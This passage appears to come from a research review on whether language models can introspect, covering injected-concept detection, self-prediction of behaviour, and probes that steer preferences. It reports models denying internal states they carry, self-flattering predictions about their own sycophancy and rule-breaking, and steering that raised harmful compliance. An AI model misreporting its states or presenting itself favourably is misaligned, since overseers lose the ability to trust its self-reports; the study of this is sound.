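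Fine-tuning can improve detection much further. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Rivera and Africa trained adapters to detect injected concepts. On concepts absent from the training, their best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2%, with no false positives, according to Macar and colleagues' summary. Rivera and Africa also fitted a function to predict how an injected vector changes the activations at a later layer. It worked about as well in the original model as in the fine-tuned one, with average cosine similarities between prediction and result of 0.79 and 0.83, respectively. But the changes pointed in different directions in the two models, and only the fine-tuned model's direction triggered a report. The training had apparently redirected an existing pathway. It also weakened the model's refusals, which is further evidence that detection and refusal interact.

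Some of Lindsey's comparisons show a similar trade-off. Anthropic trained unreleased versions of its models to avoid refusing. Some older Claude models that were reluctant to take part in these exercises did better when trained this way, but other versions often claimed to detect thoughts that were not there, so less refusal does not by itself make a model's reports more accurate.

### Detected in the middle layers, denied in the answer

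A model may answer that nothing was injected even when it carries a clear signal of the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They injected a concept at layers 21 to 42 during the opening message and a fixed reply, then removed it before asking the model about the injection. The reply was the same in every trial, so the model could not infer the injection from its own writing and had to rely on the keys and values stored from the earlier tokens.

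By default, the model almost never reported an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. The researchers then applied the logit lens to each layer. The difference in the probability of "yes" first appeared around layer 48, well after the layer where the concept was injected. It peaked at layers 58 to 62, where "yes" was much more likely with an injection, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same rise and late drop in their two larger models when those models denied an injection. On unrelated questions, injections generally made "yes" less likely, so the rise was not a general tendency to agree.

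When the prompt included a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. On the calculation used for Gemma, this raises $d$ from about 0.1 to 2.2, so the document did more than lower the threshold for answering "yes". It also made the model's internal states more informative. When the researchers asked which of nine concepts they had injected, the answers they read from the layers gave 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61 without the document. Identifying all nine perfectly would give 3.17 bits.

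The effect of a prompt is hard to predict. A prompt that included meaningless filler text and asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 84% accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection. Telling the model, falsely, that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth, so the model does not seem to detect what kind of change they made. The document that helped this model lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

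These results support the view that the layers that produce a model's reports can read a state, but training has made the model unlikely to report it. On the depth account, by contrast, the model misdescribes the state because those layers cannot read it. The Gemma result is the most direct support for the first view. The answers changed when the researchers neutralised refusal, and depth cannot explain that change because the injection was at the same layer before and after.

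The late drop in Qwen is weaker evidence because the logit lens may be inaccurate in the middle layers, and the final layers might be correcting a premature answer instead of suppressing a correct one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the drop but tested none of them: post-training may have discouraged claims of unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in pretraining text, or the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar.

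The two accounts also predict different errors. A model trained not to discuss its internal states should deny them or give a stock answer. But the models that Atkinson and colleagues trained on artificial preferences readily stated how much each attribute mattered, and were wrong. Confining the adapters to earlier layers improved their reports, although all the models had already had the same safety training. Reluctance does not explain that improvement, so each account may be right about a different failure.

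### What exactly the model detects

A correct "yes" may partly reflect a general tendency to say yes after an injection. Lederman and Mahowald showed a model a transcript of the experiment and asked whether a different model had received an injected thought. They injected concepts into the model answering the question, which had no evidence about the other one. At many layers, it said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. At layer 30 in Qwen, it said yes much more often about itself than about the other model, but a strong injection still led it to claim that it could feel hands 29% of the time. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the question about its own injected thoughts, so some real detection seems to remain at such layers. An ordinary control question, such as whether humans can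 breathe underwater, would not have revealed this bias.

Singh and colleagues object that a model may notice something unusual without knowing that the anomaly is in its own activations. In Lindsey's design, only the injected trials are unusual. They therefore added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and must keep talking about it. When Gemma could answer only "injected" or "not injected", it answered "injected" on 48.5% of these trials but on only 10.9% of the trials with a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also often mistook such prompts for injections.

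Singh and colleagues added a third option for manipulation through the prompt, which a model with only two options has no way to report. The models still confused prompt manipulation with injection. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified 40.2% of real injections and attributed 37.6% to the prompt.

A better reply to at least some of these results is that the study's best injections were at layers 2 to 8, where the network has done little processing, so changing the activations there may resemble changing the text. A model might find an injection halfway through the network easier to distinguish from a prompt. Lindsey found that Claude models could often name a concept injected over a sentence and still copy the sentence correctly. But copying shows only that the text survived the injection, not that the model knew where the concept came from. Singh and colleagues do not claim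 that the models cannot introspect, and they cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step towards the mechanistic evidence they want.

A model may also detect an injection without identifying the concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. If detection gave the model partial access to the concept, the wrong guesses should have been related to it. Starting the conversation with the concept's name helped the model more with naming the concept than with detecting the injection. When the researchers stopped injecting before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept less often for injections from layer 50 upwards. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones, as if the continuing injection had gradually made the model more likely to say the word.

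Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this, because their model could often pick the injected concept from a list after the injection had ended. The list was in random order and the model answered with a number, so a greater tendency to say the concept's name could not explain its correct answers. Across 24 prompts, better detection went with better identification (a correlation of 0.68). But with the best prompt, identification succeeded 99.9% of the time for programming and never for cats or bread, and the correlation was not significant in two larger models. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the concept's traces may persist without the model recognising them as injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot exclude this.

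The distinction between detecting an injection and naming the concept matters because of causal bypassing, where a report is accurate but does not depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett consider thought injection the only experiment that effectively rules this out. A vector for "bread" has no obvious connection with the idea of receiving an injection, so it should not directly cause the model to claim that it received one. This argument does not cover naming the concept, because the vector is directly connected with the word "bread." The best evidence of introspection from these experiments is therefore a report only that something has happened, although such a report tells us the least about the model's state.

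### An injected concept is not a trained value

These findings are harder to apply to reports about values because a trained value differs from an injected concept. A researcher keeps the injected concept active while the model answers, or at least while it reads the earlier text, whereas a trained preference comes from the weights and may be inactive when someone asks a general question about it. The injected concept also doesn't fit the conversation, and the model probably detects that mismatch. Once training has given a model a preference for quiet hotels, choosing them is part of its normal processing, so a mechanism that detects disturbances would not detect the preference, even if it were in an early layer.

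The reports also differ in how much information they require. Reporting whether a concept was injected takes one bit, and naming the concept takes one word, which the injected vector itself makes more likely. To describe one of the artificial hotel preferences, a model has to give the direction and relative importance of five attributes. Lederman and Mahowald say that self-knowledge of preferences may work by other mechanisms, and Macar and colleagues do not know whether the mechanism they found plays any part in other kinds of introspection.

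The effect of refusal training may carry over more easily, because a model that has learned to deny having thoughts could also deny having preferences. One test would be to reduce the reluctance of a model that chooses consistently but denies having any preference, without giving it new information about its choices. If it then stated preference weights that matched its choices, the information was already available to it. If it spoke freely but described ordinary tastes instead, something other than reluctance had been limiting its reports.

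## Whether models describe the values they act on

Atkinson and colleagues chose the preferences they trained into their models, so they could compare each report with known preference weights. Nobody writes down the preferences that ordinary post-training produces, so researchers have to infer them from behaviour. Even when a report matches the behaviour, they may learn little from it about the particular model. For example, an assistant that says it would refuse to help with fraud is probably right, but nearly any other assistant could accurately say the same.

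### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. They tested nine models from six labs, and ran three of the models both with and without written reasoning. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the model's rate is how often it gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that predicts it will never give in scores zero because its prediction is the same for every subject.

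They call a self-description generic if it predicts the model's behaviour no better than an answer that isn't about that model. Their main test changes the subject of the question from "you" to "capable AI agents in general" while keeping the information the same.

| Information in the prompt | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same question about AI agents in general) |
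| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same question about AI agents in general) |

More information made the predictions more accurate, but asking a model about itself did not. When the models saw the exact test questions, the average of other models' predictions about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. That comparison is a little unfair, because averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, without averaging, each model's predictions about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

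These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation belongs to the particular model:

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation possible given measurement noise. For example, if $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The measured share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, where the same subjects are hard for different models, and about 0.97 for breaking the rules of an assigned job.

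In the two evaluations of rule-breaking, there was a lot for models to know about themselves, but their self-predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11 and 0.22. These correlations were higher than those for their predictions about agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02), but no better overall than those for the average of other models' self-predictions (0.24 and 0.21). The models saw only the start of a long interaction, so they may have failed at forecasting the interaction rather than at self-knowledge.

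There is a small sign that models' self-predictions contain information specific to each model. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This isn't proof of self-knowledge, because the correlation could also arise if a model interprets the test questions differently from the other models.

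Naming the model did change the rates it predicted. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description of the situation predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for agents in general. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating. The pattern suggests that a model saying "I would not do that" is weak reassurance, since the same model gives a less flattering and equally accurate answer about AI in general.

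Larger models' self-reports were not clearly better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models scored 0.02 higher than smaller ones, but the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour taught them to predict some of it, but also changed the behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before tuning. The improvement did not spread to other behaviours. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because a model's response to one prompt is present in the activations for that prompt, whereas the frequency of a behaviour across many prompts may not be present in any single run of the network. If so, no layer contains that frequency. This cannot be true of every general disposition, because the faithful models of Atkinson and colleagues could state five weights that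 summarised their choices between any two hotels.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

The usual test of privileged access gives two models the same training records of one model's behaviour and has both predict what that model will do in new cases. The model has privileged access only if it predicts itself better than the equally informed outsider does. Even then, it may simply be the better predictor of the two. To rule this out, one can run the test in both directions. Writing $a_{MN}$ for the accuracy with which model $M$ predicts model $N$, the total advantage is

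$$(a_{MM} - a_{NM}) + (a_{NN} - a_{MN}).$$

Suppose $M$ predicts either model correctly 80% of the time, and $N$ does so 70% of the time. $M$ is then ten points more accurate than $N$ at predicting $M$, but the total is zero because $M$ is also ten points more accurate at predicting $N$.

Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, but only on relatively simple tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the test to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training each to judge claims about its own behaviour and about the other's. Training substantially improved each model's predictions of its own behaviour, but the other model's predictions were always just as accurate.

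Similarity between models can also make a model seem to introspect when it doesn't. Two models trained on much the same text tend to agree on which sentences are grammatical, so one model's answers about a sentence partly predict the probability that the other assigns to it. The prediction improves as the models become more alike. Since a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, its answers can predict its own probabilities best without any introspection. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) accounted for similarity in a study of linguistic knowledge and found no sign of privileged access.

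Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The test measures only whether the model has an advantage over an outsider, so a negative result does not show that the model makes no use of internal information. An outsider can match a model that does use it if the training records contain everything needed for a good prediction.

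### What a numeric rating measures

Asking a model about its state can change the state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9. These are affective states, not values, but the study shows the limits of what such self-ratings can measure.

Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model for a rating, then left the question and answer out of the conversation so neither could affect later turns. They also trained a linear probe for each state and read it both over the reply before the question and at the token where the answer begins.

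The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. When the probe score before the question was one standard deviation higher, the rating was only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. When the probe score after the question was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations higher. Over the ten turns, the probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose.

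Asking the model to introspect changed its activations, shifting the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same position after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the score just as much, so the interruption seems to matter more than the request to introspect.

Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings depended at least partly on the model's internal state. But a rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest and only 0.10 with the probe for happiness. Larger models' ratings did not track the state before the question any better.

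The association measured after the question may also be inflated. Martorell and Bianchi point out that the second probe reads activations from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly detect the rating itself. They measured each state only at the layer where the probe best separated a set of test texts, and did not compare reports across layers.

The result undermines introspection on values less than introspection on passing states, because a preference in the weights remains when the model is asked about it, even if the activations change. But the activations a researcher records while a model is choosing may not be the ones it uses in its later report.

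### A direction that predicts and controls choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the activations behind preferences that nobody had deliberately implanted. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B chose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included mathematics problems, stories and harmful requests. The researchers gave each task the utility score that best explained the choices, then fitted a linear probe to predict that score from the activations at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

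Three measurements in the 62-layer Gemma point to different layers:

- The probe predicted utilities best at layer 32, a depth of 0.52, although it already reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2.
- Steering worked at layers 17 to 26 and best at layer 23. The researchers added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Depending on the sign and strength, the model chose the first task anywhere from about 1% to 99% of the time.
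- Patching worked at layers 28 to 34. Copying the activations at the end of the user's message from a run with the tasks in the opposite order reversed more than half of the choices. At layer 35 and above, it reversed almost none.

These results fit a sequence in which the model evaluates each task at that task's tokens, gathers the outcome at the end-of-message token by about layer 28, and finishes reading it from there by layer 35. Above layer 35, the probe still works well, but changing the activations at that token no longer affects the choice.

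Removing the direction from the residual stream left 98% to 99% of the choices unchanged, even at layer 23, so the choices also depend on something else. In Qwen, where the probe was more accurate, steering at the best layer changed the probability of a choice by only 0.06 in a small trial with ten pairs of tasks.

In the examples that Gilg and colleagues print, Gemma's self-reports changed with the direction. Gemma rated its willingness to do a task at 0 out of 10 when they subtracted the direction and 12 out of 10 when they added it. They did not systematically measure whether its stated preferences matched its choices. Adding the direction also raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, so it may have changed the tone of everything the model wrote, including the ratings.

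Judging by depth alone, these preferences seem to form early enough for the model to report them. The choice is in place by about layer 28, a depth of 0.45, while contributions to reports peaked at 0.59 in the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues. In Gemma itself, the component that mattered most for detecting injected concepts was later still, at layer 45. But the first comparison is between different models, and the second is between different kinds of report. And the choice appears that early only when the prompt contains two tasks to choose between.

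### Acting on a state that the text does not show

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) created the state themselves. They built a vector by taking the average middle-layer activations for passages about good states, such as contentment, and subtracting the average for bad ones, such as dread. They also removed directions that vary strongly in neutral text. In each session, a model wrote six short passages about each of two "zones" with meaningless names. While the model processed one zone's passages, the researchers added the vector at the middle layer with a positive or negative sign. They then stopped adding it and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

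Steering towards the positive made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. It also made the passages about that zone more cheerful, which could explain the choice without any hidden state. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser ran a second version in which the model wrote all the passages without steering, and they added the vector only while the model reread those about one zone. The text was identical in every condition, and only the stored keys and values differed. The choice still followed the strength and sign of the vector in five of the seven models. The other two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed a robust effect only when the researchers also asked which zone the models would avoid and combined the two answers.

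The link between the state and the choice grew mainly during preference training. In OLMo-2-32B it was weak in the base model, somewhat stronger after supervised fine-tuning and close to full strength after DPO, although the vector hardly changed between stages. Preference training seems to have connected an existing representation to behaviour in this model. In a later OLMo model, DPO also produced the ability to detect injected concepts.

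Berg and Kaiser deliberately measured choices rather than self-reports. Their closest evidence on self-reports comes from an experiment in which OLMo could call a tool to remove the steering. It did so on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. In one printed transcript, the model wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and could not say how things were going, but called the tool in the same turn. This is consistent with a trained denial, but it is a single transcript. The model could also see the text it had produced under steering, so removing the steering didn't require access to an internal state.

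When the steered passages described a visit by someone called Maya, the model's own choice moved about as much as when they described a visit by the model. The ratio of the two effects was between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. The steering apparently left a record that the zone was good or bad, not that the model had been in a good or bad state there. If asked about its own state, the model might therefore have no record of it to report, whichever layer holds the record about the zone.

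Neither study compares how deep in the layers a preference sits with how accurately the model reports it. Gilg and colleagues varied the layer but measured the model's choices rather than its reports, and Berg and Kaiser steered only the middle layer.

### Four causes of a wrong self-description

A model may misdescribe its values because the layers that produce the report cannot use a preference it has. It may have learned a way of answering, such as denying all preferences or presenting itself favourably. It may be repeating a generic description of AI assistants learned from text. Or it may have no stable preference to describe. The table shows the result to expect if each cause acts alone.

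| Cause | Choices after rewording the options | Report after reducing reluctance | Report after training the same preference into earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference the report cannot use | Stay the same | Still wrong | Improves |
| Trained way of answering | Stay the same | Improves | Still wrong |
| Generic description | Stay the same | Still wrong | Still wrong |
| No stable preference | Change | Nothing to match | Nothing to match |

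It makes sense to check first whether a model's values are stable, because otherwise the other tests have no correct answer to compare its reports with. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Rozen and colleagues, who found that the apparent consistency of a model's values depends strongly on how one elicits them. Values can also change with the role a model plays. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to act as a sadistic character, its utilities had a slightly negative correlation (−0.15) with those of the default assistant, so a report that is accurate for the assistant can be wrong for the character. Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases where the measured rates were too noisy or too constant to predict, so instability alone cannot explain the low scores they found.

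Asking the same question about AI in general helps to show whether an answer is a trained response. In one evaluation of harmful behaviour, models denied everything when the question named a particular model, but gave graded and partly accurate answers about agents in general. They had usable information, but naming a model in the question suppressed it. Detection also rose in Gemma after researchers neutralised refusal, so in both cases changing the model's willingness to answer was enough to change its report.

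A model that relies on a generic description, by contrast, gives much the same answer whichever assistant it is asked to describe, and its answer stays the same when training changes its behaviour. But a model that has a preference it cannot use when describing itself would produce the same pattern. The two causes often occur together, because a model that cannot use its actual preference still has to answer, and a description of a typical assistant is the obvious substitute. The low scores that Blandfort and Pawar found are compatible with either cause.

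Only an intervention on the preference can separate these two explanations. If the model can report the same preference once training confines it to earlier layers, then the model was already able to describe the preference but lacked access to it. If the report stays generic even then, the model may never have learned to connect the preference with questions about itself. Atkinson and colleagues have run this experiment for artificial preferences, but nobody appears to have run it for those that ordinary post-training produces.

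A first test could use the direction that Gilg and colleagues found to steer Gemma towards fiction and away from mathematics, one layer at a time. At each layer, researchers would record Gemma's choices and ask it to describe how much it values each subject. Asking which of two tasks it prefers would only repeat the choice. If steering at layer 10 changed both the choices and the description, while steering at layer 23 changed only the choices, depth would be a good explanation for the mismatch. Asking Gemma the same question about another assistant would serve as a control, because steering that makes fiction sound appealing could change any answer about fiction.
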